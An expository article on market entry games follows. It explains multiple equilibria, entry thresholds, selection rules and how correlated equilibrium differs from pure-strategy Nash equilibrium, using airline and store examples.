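# Correlated equilibrium and pure-strategy Nash equilibrium in market entry games: when their predictions agree and when they differ

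## Entry games and why they have more than one equilibrium

An entry game models a market in which several firms choose at the same time whether to enter, and each firm that enters lowers the others' profits. For example, two airlines might be deciding whether to fly a route with enough passengers to support only one of them. If either airline flies the route alone, it makes money and its rival has no reason to join it. So there are two stable outcomes, and someone who knew both airlines' costs and the exact number of passengers still could not say which airline would end up with the route.

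The same difficulty comes up with car dealers in small towns, fast-food outlets and discount stores. An economist's prediction in such cases depends on how they define "stable". The usual definition is pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, in which each firm makes a definite choice that is best given what the others do. Correlated equilibrium is a looser definition, in which signals may link the firms' choices. The two definitions sometimes lead to the same prediction and sometimes to quite different ones.

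### Why a route may have room for only one airline

The usual reason is fixed cost. Bresnahan and Reiss (1987), in *Do Entry Conditions Vary across Markets?*, explain this in terms of market size. A firm's variable profit (revenue minus the costs that rise with output) grows in proportion to the number of customers, while its fixed cost stays the same. A single firm therefore breaks even only if the market reaches a certain size, called the monopoly entry threshold. A second firm typically needs a larger market, the duopoly entry threshold, because it has to share the customers and competition may push prices down. A market between the two thresholds can support only one firm.

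Suppose an airline must pay a fixed cost of $2 million a year to serve a route. It would earn $3 million a year in variable profit if it served the route alone, or $1 million if it shared the route with one other airline. After the fixed cost, a single airline makes $1 million, while two airlines lose $1 million each. Because variable profit is proportional to the number of passengers, one airline would break even on a route two-thirds this size, and two would break even on a route twice this size. The duopoly threshold is therefore three times the monopoly threshold.

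Bresnahan and Reiss studied retail and professional trades in small, isolated American towns and found that this ratio varied greatly between industries. The range of town sizes with room for exactly one firm is therefore wide in some trades and narrow in others.

### The payoff table

Each of the two airlines is a potential entrant, meaning a firm that could enter the market, whether or not it does. Airline i earns a profit of mᵢ if it enters alone, −dᵢ if both enter, and 0 if it stays out. In each cell below, airline 1's profit comes first.

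| | Airline 2 enters | Airline 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline 1 enters** | −d₁, −d₂ | m₁, 0 |
| **Airline 1 stays out** | 0, m₂ | 0, 0 |

When the route has room for only one airline, all four numbers m₁, m₂, d₁ and d₂ are positive. In the example above, each is $1 million. The sum mᵢ + dᵢ is the competitive effect on airline i, the amount by which the other airline's entry lowers airline i's profit. In the example, this effect is $2 million.

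The game makes the strong assumption of complete information, meaning that both airlines know every number in the table. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, gives the usual defence that the firms have settled into a long-run equilibrium and know their own and their rivals' profits in detail. This is more plausible for a route that the same carriers have considered every year for decades than for a market that has just opened. Economists studying the market usually know less than the firms. For example, Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets*, assumed that part of each airline's profit on a route is known to all the airlines but missing from the data.

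### Three equilibria

The table has four action profiles. An action profile is a list of what every firm does, such as "airline 1 enters, airline 2 stays out". Making predictions from the table requires a solution concept, a rule that determines which outcomes of a game count as predictions.

A firm's best response is the action that earns it the most given what the other firms do. If airline 2 stays out, airline 1's best response is to enter, because m₁ is greater than 0. If airline 2 enters, airline 1's best response is to stay out, because 0 is greater than −d₁. The same is true for airline 2. A pure-strategy Nash equilibrium is an action profile in which every firm plays a best response, so no firm gains by changing only its own action.

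If both airlines enter, each would do better by staying out, and if neither enters, each would do better by entering. If exactly one enters, it would lose m by staying out, and its rival would lose d by entering. So the game has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, each with a different airline as the only entrant.

There is a third equilibrium if firms can randomise. In a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium at least one firm chooses by chance, each firm independently of the others. Let p₂ be the probability that airline 2 enters. Airline 1 then expects to earn

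(1 − p₂)m₁ − p₂d₁

by entering, and 0 by staying out. It will only randomise if these are equal, which requires p₂ = m₁/(m₁ + d₁). By the same argument p₁ = m₂/(m₂ + d₂). With m = d = 1, both probabilities are 1/2.

This game has no other equilibria. If airline 2 enters with a probability below 1/2, airline 1 should enter for certain, and then airline 2 should stay out. If the probability is above 1/2, airline 1 should stay out, and then airline 2 should enter for certain. Both cases lead to one of the two pure equilibria.

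The mixed equilibrium is a poor outcome for the airlines. Half the time exactly one of them flies, a quarter of the time neither does, and a quarter of the time both do and lose money. Each expects to earn 0, the same as if it had stayed out. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, compared two firms facing a market with room for one to the players in the "battle of the sexes", a textbook game in which two people want to coordinate but disagree about how. Both firms want to avoid a duopoly, but each wants to be the monopolist.

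In the mixed equilibrium, airline 2's probability of entering depends on airline 1's profits, not its own, so airline 2 enters more often if the route becomes more profitable for airline 1. An airline that thinks its rival is even slightly less likely to enter than the equilibrium probability will enter for certain. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models where firms enter and leave over time. When these models have several equilibria, there are typically two stable ones that mirror each other and an unstable symmetric one.

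De Paula (2012) observed in *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria* that most economists who estimate entry games leave out mixed strategies. Their reasons are partly practical. Ciliberto and Tamer left out mixed strategies to keep the computation simple, but noted that their method could accommodate them.

### When profits differ from market to market

So far the route has had room for exactly one airline, but some real routes are unprofitable for any airline and others can support two. To see what the game predicts across all of these routes, we hold the competitive effect on each airline fixed at Δᵢ = mᵢ + dᵢ and let mᵢ, the profit from entering alone, take any value, including negative ones. Each airline then falls into one of three groups.

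If mᵢ is below 0, the airline loses money even without a rival on the route, so it never enters. If mᵢ is above Δᵢ, it makes money even against its rival, so it always enters. If mᵢ is between 0 and Δᵢ, it enters only if its rival stays out. (Exact ties do not matter for what follows.) Each of the two airlines falls into one of these three groups, which gives nine cases. The table lists who enters in the pure-strategy Nash equilibria of each case.

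| | Airline 2 never enters (m₂ < 0) | Airline 2 enters only if alone (0 < m₂ < Δ₂) | Airline 2 always enters (m₂ > Δ₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Airline 1 never enters (m₁ < 0)** | neither | airline 2 | airline 2 |
| **Airline 1 enters only if alone (0 < m₁ < Δ₁)** | airline 1 | **either one** | airline 2 |
| **Airline 1 always enters (m₁ > Δ₁)** | airline 1 | airline 1 | both |

Grouping the cases by equilibrium outcome gives five regions: neither airline enters, both enter, only airline 1 enters, only airline 2 enters, and a middle region with more than one equilibrium, called the multiplicity region. On a plot of m₁ against m₂, the multiplicity region is a rectangle with sides Δ₁ and Δ₂. There, each airline would enter if its rival stayed out but not if its rival entered. Everywhere else, at least one airline has the same best response whatever its rival does, so the outcome is unique even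 if firms can randomise.

Economists have used this division since the early 1990s. *Entry in Monopoly Market* (Bresnahan and Reiss, 1990) used inequalities of this kind to build a statistical model of new-car dealers in isolated towns, and *Empirical models of discrete games* (Bresnahan and Reiss, 1991) extended the approach to discrete games in general. *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (Koh, 2022) still uses the division as its running example.

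No mild extra assumption removes the rectangle. Its area is Δ₁ times Δ₂, so it disappears only if one of the two competitive effects is zero, meaning that at least one airline is unaffected by the other's presence. Molinari credits Bjorn and Vuong (1984) with the point that the condition that guarantees a unique prediction also removes the interaction that the economist set out to study.

The share of markets in the multiplicity region depends on how the two airlines' profits move together. Suppose that Δ₁ = Δ₂ = 2 and that, across many routes, m₁ and m₂ are spread evenly between −2 and 4, independently of each other. Each of the table's nine cells, including the multiplicity region, then holds a ninth of the routes. If the two airlines instead always have identical profits, all routes fall in the three diagonal cells, and the multiplicity region holds a third of them.

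The second case may be more realistic, because whatever attracts one firm to a place tends to attract its rivals too. Ciliberto and Tamer found that the unobserved parts of airlines' profits were correlated, and Koh found substantial correlation among those of McDonald's, Burger King and Wendy's.

### What this means for a forecast

On a route in the multiplicity region, profits alone do not fix the outcome. In one respect this does little harm. Both pure equilibria have exactly one airline on the route, so an economist who only wants to know how many firms a market will have can ignore the question of which one it is. Bresnahan and Reiss took advantage of this in the 1990 paper on car dealers, where they estimated the market sizes needed to support one dealer and two, and concluded that a monopoly dealer does not block the entry of a second. (The mixed equilibrium would spoil the trick,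 since it can produce zero, one or two entrants.)

Often, though, it matters which firm enters. Ciliberto and Tamer estimated that American, Delta and United affect their competitors' profits differently than Southwest and the low-cost carriers do, so an airline considering a route has reason to care which competitor already serves it.

A forecaster who wants a single answer has to add a selection rule, which determines which equilibrium the firms play when there are several. Formally, the rule assigns each outcome a probability, which is positive only for equilibria and may differ from market to market. Molinari lists several rules that economists have tried. Bjorn and Vuong used a constant probability. Berry (1992), studying airlines, tried two rules, one in which the incumbent moves first and one in which the most profitable firm does. Either rule determines which firm enters, because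 the first mover takes the route and the other stays away. Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010) estimated the rule from data on contractors' decisions about whether to bid on highway projects in California.

Theory gives little guidance on which selection rule is right, and the choice can change the estimates. De Paula adds that even a rule that fits past data well may fail when policy changes, because anything that draws the firms' attention to one equilibrium can lead them all to expect it and so to play it. For example, a government that announces a subsidy for one airline changes that airline's profits, but the announcement may also lead all the airlines to expect that the subsidized one will enter.

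The predicted effect of a subsidy can depend heavily on the selection rule. If m = d = 1 and airline 1 receives half a million dollars for entering, then m₁ = 1.5 and d₁ = 0.5, and the route is still in the multiplicity region. If airline 1 already had the route, the subsidy pays it for what it was doing anyway. If airline 2 had it, airline 1 still stays out because it would lose money by entering. In the mixed equilibrium, the subsidy has a perverse effect. Airline 1 still enters half the time, but airline 2 now enters three quarters of the time, so the chance that airline 1 has the route to itself falls from 1/4 to 1/8. Only a subsidy of more than $1 million gives a single prediction, because it moves the route out of the multiplicity region, and airline 1 enters while airline 2 stays out. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* also uses an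 entry subsidy to show that equilibrium selection can have a large effect on predictions about which firm enters.

The alternative is to use no selection rule and forecast a set of probabilities, as Ciliberto and Tamer did. The probability that airline 1 flies alone is at least the probability that this is the only equilibrium, and at most that probability plus the probability of being in the multiplicity region. In the example with independent profits, airline 1 has between three ninths and four ninths of the routes to itself. With identical profits, it has between none and a third of them to itself, a range too wide to be very informative.

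The size of the set of equilibria depends on the solution concept as well as on profits. With m = d = 1, pure-strategy Nash equilibrium allows two outcomes, mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium adds a lottery over all four action profiles, and correlated equilibrium allows a continuum of such lotteries.

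## What pure-strategy Nash equilibrium predicts with many potential entrants

When two airlines compete for a route with room for one, exactly one enters in each pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, but it could be either airline. With more firms, the number of entrants is still the same in every pure-strategy equilibrium, though which firms enter can vary, as long as each firm cares only about how many rivals it has. If firms also care who their rivals are, the number of entrants can differ between equilibria, and sometimes no pure-strategy equilibrium exists.

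### Identical firms

Suppose that K identical firms are considering a market. If k of them enter, each entrant earns π(k), which falls as k rises, and the firms that stay out earn 0. Let n* be the largest k, up to K, for which π(k) is at least 0. (As before, exact ties do not matter.)

Every pure equilibrium has exactly n* entrants. If more than n* firms entered, each entrant would lose money and do better by staying out. If fewer than n* entered, another firm could enter and make a profit. With exactly n* entrants, no firm wants to change its decision, because those in the market make money and one more firm would not. The same reasoning holds whichever firms enter, so any group of n* firms forms an equilibrium.

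For example, take three firms with π(1) = 3, π(2) = 1 and π(3) = −1. Here n* = 2, and there are three pure equilibria, one for each firm that might stay out. In general, the number of pure equilibria is the number of ways to choose n* firms out of K. With K = 26 and n* = 11, there are 7,726,160 equilibria.

### Counting entrants instead of naming them

Because the number of entrants is unique, the approach used for car dealers also works with more than two firms, without a selection rule. In *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, Bresnahan and Reiss (1991) applied it to doctors, dentists, druggists, plumbers and tire dealers in 202 isolated American towns. In their model, a town has N firms if the Nth makes a profit and one more would not.

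Bresnahan and Reiss used the model to estimate the market size needed to support each number of firms. A single druggist or tire dealer needed a town of about 500 people. In a version of the model where all firms in a trade have the same fixed costs, two doctors needed a market about three times as large as one doctor did, which suggests that competition from the second doctor reduced profits. Going from three doctors to four required hardly more than a proportional increase in market size. They concluded that most of the effect of entry on competition comes with the second and third firms.

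Their model assumes that whatever the economist cannot see about a town's profitability is the same for every firm in it. That may be reasonable for dentists, but it is harder to accept for airlines, which have hubs in different cities. Berry (1992), in *Estimation of a Model of Entry in the Airline Industry*, therefore let the firms differ. The data covered 1,219 routes between large American cities in 1980, with up to 26 potential entrants on a route and as many as 11 actual ones. In Berry's model, airline i earns

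v(N) + φᵢ

on a route with N entrants. The first term falls as N rises and is the same for every airline. The second is specific to the airline, and can be thought of as minus its fixed cost.

The crucial assumption is that rivals affect a firm's profit only through their number. Delta's profit, for example, may depend on whether it has one competitor or two, but not on whether a competitor is American or Southwest. Berry acknowledged that this is restrictive, but defended it as a way to get a model that economists could estimate.

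To see why the assumption is enough, define a firm's tolerance as the largest number of entrants, itself included, at which it still makes a profit. In an equilibrium with N entrants, every entrant has a tolerance of at least N, and every firm that stays out has a tolerance of at most N, since otherwise it would enter. Suppose another equilibrium had M > N entrants. Those M firms would all have a tolerance above N, so none of them could stay out in the first equilibrium. The first equilibrium would then have at least M entrants, which contradicts its having only N.

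This proof does not require v to be the same for every firm. As Bontemps and Sampaio (2019), in *Entry games for the airline industry*, point out, the result still holds if some firms are more sensitive than others to the number of rivals. The equilibrium number is the largest n such that at least n firms would make a profit in a market of n firms. (This is the same calculation as the h-index for scientists, with firms in place of papers and tolerances in place of citations.)

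Differences between firms also narrow down who enters. Suppose v(1) = 5, v(2) = 3 and v(3) = 1, and three airlines have fixed costs of 0.5, 2.5 and 2.8. Airline 1 makes money even if both of the others enter, while airlines 2 and 3 each make money only with at most one competitor. So n* = 2, and in every pure equilibrium airline 1 enters along with either airline 2 or airline 3.

Using only the number of entrants discards the data on which firms entered. Bontemps and Sampaio note that this makes the estimates less precise. It is also a problem for anyone who, like Berry, wants to know what makes a particular airline profitable on a particular route. To use the airlines' identities, Berry had to assume a selection rule.

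### When it matters who the rivals are

Bontemps and Sampaio concede that Berry's assumption may look extreme for an industry with both full-service and low-cost carriers. Ciliberto and Tamer found that the assumption fails in American data, where airlines with a larger presence at an airport reduce their competitors' profits more.

When competitive effects differ in this way, even the number of entrants may vary across equilibria. Suppose one large store and two small ones are considering entering a town. The large store and each small store lower each other's profit by 3, while the two small stores lower each other's profit by 1.

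| | Alone | With one small store | With the large store | With both other stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Large store's profit** | 4 | 1 | – | −2 |
| **Each small store's profit** | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

If the large store enters alone, it earns 4, and neither small store joins because a small store that did would lose 1. If the two small stores enter, they earn 1 each, and the large store stays out because it would lose 2 by entering. These are the only pure equilibria, so the number of entrants can be either one or two.

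This is a serious problem for the counting method. Two towns could have the same potential profits, yet one could have a single store and the other two. An economist who inferred profitability from the number of stores would conclude that the second town was the better market. Ciliberto and Tamer give the same case, in which either one large firm or two small ones could enter, as a reason for their method, which doesn't require the number of entrants to be unique.

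Other studies use less drastic solutions. Bontemps and Sampaio describe a study by Cleeren and colleagues (2010) that sorted supermarkets into two types, traditional chains and discounters, and treated all firms of the same type as interchangeable. Cleeren and colleagues still needed a selection rule, and chose the equilibrium with the most traditional chains, reasoning that those had probably arrived first. Koh, by contrast, allowed each of three burger chains to have a different effect on each of the other two, and used no selection rule.

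### When there is no pure equilibrium

An entry game with two firms always has at least one pure equilibrium, as the nine cases in the previous section showed, but a game with three or more firms may have none. Kline and Tamer (2024) give an example in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*. An odd number of firms are arranged in a ring, and entry is profitable for each firm exactly when the next firm stays out.

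Take three firms, so that firm 1 watches firm 2, firm 2 watches firm 3, and firm 3 watches firm 1. Suppose firm 1 enters. Then firm 3 stays out, so firm 2 enters, and firm 1 should have stayed out. Suppose instead that firm 1 stays out. Then firm 3 enters, so firm 2 stays out, and firm 1 should have entered. Neither choice by firm 1 is consistent with the others' best responses, so the game has no pure equilibrium. (With four firms the problem disappears, because every other firm can enter.)

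The ring qualifies as an entry game because every entrant can harm every other. For example, let each firm earn 1 if it enters alone, and let the next firm's entry lower this by 2 and the previous firm's entry by 0.5. A firm that enters then earns 1 or 0.5 if the next firm stays out, and −1 or −1.5 if the next firm enters. The example is unusual because the strong effects run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the firms could instead be ranked by strength, so that each one's decision depended only on stronger firms, letting them decide in order from the strongest down would give a pure equilibrium.

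Kline and Tamer mention that a pure equilibrium also exists whenever competitive effects are symmetric and add up. Each possible set of entrants can be scored by adding up what each entrant would earn alone and subtracting the competitive effect once for every pair of entrants. When a firm enters or leaves, the score changes by exactly the change in that firm's profit. No firm can therefore gain by moving from the set with the highest score, so that set is a pure equilibrium. In the store example, which satisfies this condition, the large store alone has a score of 4 and the two small stores have a score of 3. Any single move from either set lowers the score, so both sets are equilibria, and the condition does not guarantee a unique number of entrants.

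It is hard to say how often real markets resemble the ring. A ring requires quite lopsided effects, and none of the studies above reports finding one, but an economist who estimates a separate effect for each pair of firms cannot rule it out in advance. Henry and Mourifié (2013), in *Nonparametric Sharp Bounds for Payoffs in 2 × 2 Games*, describe the guarantee that an equilibrium exists as one of the main arguments for allowing firms to randomise. They also show that even a game with two firms can have no pure-strategy equilibrium if one of them benefits from the other's presence. For instance, a café might want to open wherever a department store does, while the department store wants to avoid the café. That is not an entry game in the sense used here, because one firm's entry helps the other.

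### Should predictions allow only definite choices?

Firms do not seem to decide on entry at random. Opening a store or starting a route is a large investment that managers debate for months. This is an argument for pure strategies, but not a decisive one, because a firm's deliberate choice can still look random to rivals who do not know its reasons.

A better argument for pure equilibria is that no firm wants to change its decision after it sees what the others did. Mixed equilibria lack this property. In the game with π(1) = 3, π(2) = 1 and π(3) = −1, there is a mixed equilibrium in which each firm enters with probability 3/4. The chance that exactly two firms enter is then 27/64, or about 42%. The other 58% of the time, at least one firm regrets its choice, because either all three enter and lose money, or too few enter and a firm that stayed out has missed a profit.

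In the same example, pure-strategy Nash equilibrium predicts exactly two firms in the market. The mixed equilibrium gives positive probability to every number of firms from zero to three, so no single observation could contradict it.

The main objection to pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, apart from non-existence, is that it does not explain how firms come to play an equilibrium. Each of the three firms may know that the market has room for two, but it cannot work out from the payoffs whether it is one of the two. If each firm expects both others to enter, none enters, and if each expects only one other to enter, all three enter and each loses 1. The equilibrium condition assumes that firms predict each other correctly, which is hardest to explain when there are millions of equilibria.

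A selection rule based on the order of entry, like Berry's, settles which firms enter but leaves open what determines the order. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of models in which firms decide repeatedly over time, lists one set of conditions that together guarantee a unique equilibrium: the game ends at a known date, the firms start out identical, and only one firm can invest in each period. Relaxing just one condition can allow multiple equilibria.

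Multiple equilibria may still be less common in such models. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* found them in only 3.31% of the parameter combinations it examined. These were mostly cases where two firms could not both make a profit, which is where the coordination problem arises.

### Can firms find an equilibrium by revising their decisions?

Defenders of pure-strategy Nash equilibrium reply that its prediction can hold even if firms mispredict each other at the start, because entry is visible and lasts for years. If three firms open in a town with room for two, they will notice and one will eventually close, so an economist who looks at the town later will see two firms.

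Koh (2022), in *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games*, calls an outcome stable if no firm wants to change its action after observing everybody else's. When firms know all the profits in the game, the stable outcomes are exactly the pure-strategy Nash equilibria. Koh shows that the same holds when each firm knows only its own profits, as long as those profits depend only on its own circumstances and on who has entered. A firm does not need to know its rivals' costs to predict their actions, because it observes those actions directly.

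This makes the assumption of complete information much easier to accept, though not in every market. Koh quotes the founder of Tully's Coffee, who explained that the chain opened across the street from Starbucks because Starbucks was good at finding locations. In that case, a firm also learns something about the quality of a site from a rival's entry.

Whether revision leads to an equilibrium depends on the game. It does when identical firms move one at a time, because a firm leaves whenever there are more than n* in the market and another enters whenever there are fewer, until there are exactly n*. Which firms end up in the market depends on who moved first. Revision also leads to an equilibrium when firms' effects on each other are symmetric and add up, because every profitable move raises the score, which cannot rise forever.

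In the ring, the firms' responses never settle into an equilibrium. If firm 1 starts alone in the market, firm 2 enters because firm 3 is out. That makes firm 1 unprofitable, so it leaves. Firm 3 then enters and drives out firm 2, after which firm 1 returns and drives out firm 3. The market is back where it started, and it keeps alternating between one firm and two for as long as the firms keep responding. An economist who observes such a market at a single date will always see an outcome that some firm is about to change.

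The argument also assumes that changing course costs little; Koh treats the cost as negligible next to long-run profits. Suppose instead that, in the three-firm example, each entrant's costs include 1.5 that it cannot recover by closing. If all three enter by mistake, each loses 1 by staying but would lose 1.5 by closing, so all three stay. The town then has three firms permanently, although every pure equilibrium has two.

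In Berry's data, airlines started service on more than 20% of the routes and left about 14% of them between the first and third quarters of 1980. These rates probably overstate normal turnover, because deregulation was recent. They suggest that airlines could revise their decisions quickly, as the argument requires, but also that many routes had not yet settled when the data were collected.

The reply is weakest when an economist wants to predict the effects of a change before it happens. Kline and Tamer point out that even if long experience has led firms to a Nash equilibrium in the existing data, they may not play one at first under a new policy. Each hypothetical change, such as adding an airline or a subsidy, also creates another game that might have no pure equilibrium. For such predictions, Kline and Tamer see advantages in correlated equilibrium, which always exists and in which firms'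 choices can be random and correlated.

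## What a correlated equilibrium is

In a correlated equilibrium, each firm sees a private signal before it chooses, and these signals may be related. Each firm makes a definite choice, but the choices look random and may be correlated to an outsider who cannot see the signals. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974.

### Choosing on private signals

Forges and Ray (2024) describe one of Aumann's examples in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, a review named after Aumann's paper. A device picks A, B or C with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether the letter is A, and player 2 learns only whether it is C.

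Two airlines considering a route that can support only one of them could use the same device. Suppose airline 1 enters only if the letter is A, and airline 2 enters only if it is C. Then each airline has the route to itself a third of the time, and neither enters if the letter is B. An airline that stays out does not know whether its rival has entered.

The general definition has three parts: a set of possible states of the world with their probabilities, the signal each firm receives about the state, and a plan for each firm that gives its action for every signal it might receive. These form a correlated equilibrium if no firm can raise its expected profit by changing only its own plan. The signals could be rumours or remarks at a trade conference, as long as they help a firm guess what its rivals will do. They need not contain information about profits, which the firms already know.

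### Recommendations from a mediator

The definition has a simpler form without states and signals. A mediator draws an action profile from a probability distribution that all the firms know and tells each firm only its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if every firm wants to obey, given that the others will.

The two forms allow exactly the same distributions over outcomes. Signals can produce every distribution that recommendations can, because a recommendation is a kind of signal. For the converse, suppose a consultant privately rates a route for airline 1 as high, medium or low, and gives airline 2 a related rating. Airline 1 enters after a high or medium rating. After a high rating, it thinks its rival has a 10% chance of entering, and after a medium rating, a 40% chance. With m = d = 1, entering is profitable if this chance is below 50%, so airline 1 is right to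 enter in both cases.

If Airline 1 sees only the word "enter" instead of its rating, it no longer knows which of the two ratings it would have received, so its estimate of the chance that its rival will enter is an average of 10% and 40%. That is still below 50%, so it still enters. In general, an action that is best after each of several signals is also best for a firm that knows only that it received one of them.

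The mediator therefore doesn't need to exist. To find what could happen under every possible arrangement of signals, an economist only has to find the distributions of recommendations that firms would obey. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) uses this form because it makes the set of equilibria easier to calculate. *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game by Observing its Correlated Equilibria* (Wang and Graham, 2010) uses it in a method for estimating games such as entry games.

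The forms do differ in what firms believe when they choose. Airline 1's estimate was either 10% or 40% with the ratings, but is a single number between the two with the recommendation. Forges and Ray credit Bach and Perea (2020) with pointing out this difference, which matters to someone who surveys managers about their expectations, but not to someone who only observes which firms enter.

### The obedience constraints

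Let p(a) be the probability that the mediator draws action profile a. Write aᵢ for firm i's part of the profile, a₋ᵢ for everyone else's part, and uᵢ for firm i's profit. The distribution p is a correlated equilibrium if, for every firm i, every action aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ,

Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where both sums run over all the possible a₋ᵢ. These inequalities are the obedience constraints. The left side is what firm i earns by obeying, counting only the cases in which it hears aᵢ. The right side is what it would earn by playing bᵢ in those same cases. Strictly speaking, the firm should use probabilities conditional on having heard aᵢ, but that means dividing both sides by the same positive number, so it makes no difference.

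With two airlines, let p₁₀ be the probability that only airline 1 enters, p₀₁ that only airline 2 does, p₁₁ that both do, and p₀₀ that neither does. If airline 1 hears "enter", its rival has heard either "stay out", in which case airline 1 earns m₁ by entering, or "enter", in which case it loses d₁. It obeys if its expected gain is at least as large as its expected loss, that is, if p₁₀m₁ ≥ p₁₁d₁. If it hears "stay out", entering anyway would earn m₁ on an empty route or lose d₁ on an occupied one, so it obeys if p₀₀m₁ ≤ p₀₁d₁. Airline 2 has two matching constraints.

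| | Hears "enter" | Hears "stay out" |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline 1 obeys if** | p₁₀m₁ ≥ p₁₁d₁ | p₀₀m₁ ≤ p₀₁d₁ |
| **Airline 2 obeys if** | p₀₁m₂ ≥ p₁₁d₂ | p₀₀m₂ ≤ p₁₀d₂ |

When m = d = 1, the four constraints require "both" and "neither" each to be no more likely than "only airline 1" and no more likely than "only airline 2". Von Stengel derives the same inequalities in *Correlated Equilibria* for a game with different payoffs. They are the same because the constraints depend only on what a player would gain or lose by switching, and those amounts are equal in the two games.

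Here is how the rule applies to six distributions.

| Neither | Only airline 1 | Only airline 2 | Both | Correlated equilibrium? | Mixture of Nash equilibria? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | yes | yes |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | yes | no |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | yes | no |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | no | no |
| 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | no | no |

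### A lottery that Nash equilibrium cannot produce

The table's third row shows the distribution that Aumann's device produces. An airline that hears "enter" knows its rival has heard "stay out", so it will earn 1 by entering. An airline that hears "stay out" thinks its rival is equally likely to enter or stay out. Its expected payoff from entering is (1/2)(1) − (1/2)(1) = 0, the same as from staying out, so it has no reason to disobey.

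Aumann's lottery leaves the route empty a third of the time and never has two airlines on it. No mixture of Nash equilibria does both. In each pure equilibrium exactly one airline enters, so a mixture that sometimes leaves the route empty must include the mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which both airlines sometimes enter.

This equilibrium depends on the correlation between the airlines' decisions. Each airline enters a third of the time overall. If they did so independently, as in the last row of the table, the result would not be an equilibrium. An airline facing a rival that enters a third of the time expects to earn 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 by entering, so it would never stay out. Under Aumann's device, hearing "stay out" raises an airline's estimate of the chance that its rival has entered from 1/3 to 1/2, which is just enough to deter it.

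The example does not depend on an exact tie. If m were 1.1 instead of 1, an airline told to "stay out" would disobey, but a slightly different lottery, which leaves the route empty 31.25% of the time and gives it to each airline 34.375% of the time, would be a correlated equilibrium. No mixture of Nash equilibria can produce this lottery either, for the same reason as before.

When the letter is B, both airlines stay out of a profitable route, and each would enter if it learned that the other had stayed out. Correlated equilibrium therefore lacks the property that made pure-strategy equilibria attractive, which is that no firm wants to change its decision after seeing the others'. It only requires each firm to make the best choice given the information it has at the time.

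Economists often introduce correlated equilibrium as a way for players to do better than in any Nash equilibrium. Aumann's example is the game of chicken, where two players each choose to dare or yield, with daring corresponding to entering a market. If both yield, each gets 6; if only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7; and if both dare, each gets 0. A lottery with equal chances of both yielding, only the first player daring, and only the second daring pays each player 5 on average. No mixture of Nash equilibria pays both players that much.

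The obedience constraints in chicken are the same as those in an entry game with m = 1 and d = 2, but the benefit does not extend to entry. A player who yields in chicken is better off if the other player yields too, while an airline that stays out earns 0 whatever its rival does. In the entry game, the lottery gives each airline an expected profit of 1/3, less than the 1/2 it would expect if a coin toss decided who got the route. Whenever a route has room for only one of two airlines, their combined profit cannot exceed the larger of m₁ and m₂, and a pure equilibrium achieves that maximum. With two airlines, correlated equilibrium is therefore worth considering because it allows different outcomes, not because it allows higher total profits.

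### Why one always exists

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. If the firms' recommendations are independent, a firm learns nothing about its rivals from its own recommendation, so the obedience constraints are the same as the conditions for Nash equilibrium. Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium, possibly a mixed one, so every finite game has a correlated equilibrium.

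Hart and Schmeidler's *Existence of Correlated Equilibria* (1989) gave a more elementary proof that correlated equilibria exist, one that does not rely on Nash equilibrium. It also extended the result to infinite games, including some that have no Nash equilibrium. The proof for finite games, which von Stengel sets out step by step, uses an imaginary contest between the mediator and an adversary. The mediator picks an action profile, and the adversary picks a firm and a way for it to disobey, such as firm 2 staying out when told to enter. If the mediator's profile gives the firm that recommendation, the mediator scores whatever the firm would lose by disobeying, which is negative if the firm would gain. Otherwise the score is 0. A correlated equilibrium is a lottery over profiles that gives the mediator an expected score of at least 0 whatever the adversary does.

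The minimax theorem, a basic result about two-player contests of this kind, implies that such a lottery exists as long as the mediator could get at least 0 if it knew the adversary's probabilities in advance.

When each firm has two actions, the mediator has a simple way to do this. Suppose that, for some firm, the adversary picks "stay out when you hear 'enter'" with probability y and "enter when you hear 'stay out'" with probability z. The mediator tells this firm to enter with probability x = z/(y + z), independently of what it tells the others. Then xy = (1 − x)z, so the adversary's plan turns "enter" into "stay out" as often as the reverse. The firm enters as often as before, and its rivals' actions are independent of its own, so on average it gains nothing by disobeying. The mediator does the same for every firm and scores 0. *Computation of exact equilibria* (Farina, 2024) gives a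 shorter version of the proof for coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker concept defined below.

The ring of three firms from the previous section has no pure equilibrium. Each firm earns 1 if it enters alone, the next firm's entry lowers this by 2, and the previous firm's entry lowers it by 0.5. Suppose a mediator picks one of the three firms at random and tells it to enter and the others to stay out. The chosen firm earns 1, so it obeys. A firm told to stay out knows that one rival has entered, but not which one. By entering too, it would lose 1 if the rival is the next firm and earn 0.5 if the rival is the previous firm. It would lose 0.25 on average, so it also obeys.

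This correlated equilibrium always has exactly one entrant, even though no outcome with one entrant is a Nash equilibrium. It is an equilibrium only because the two firms that stay out don't know which firm entered. If the mediator named the entrant, the firm whose previous firm is the entrant would enter too.

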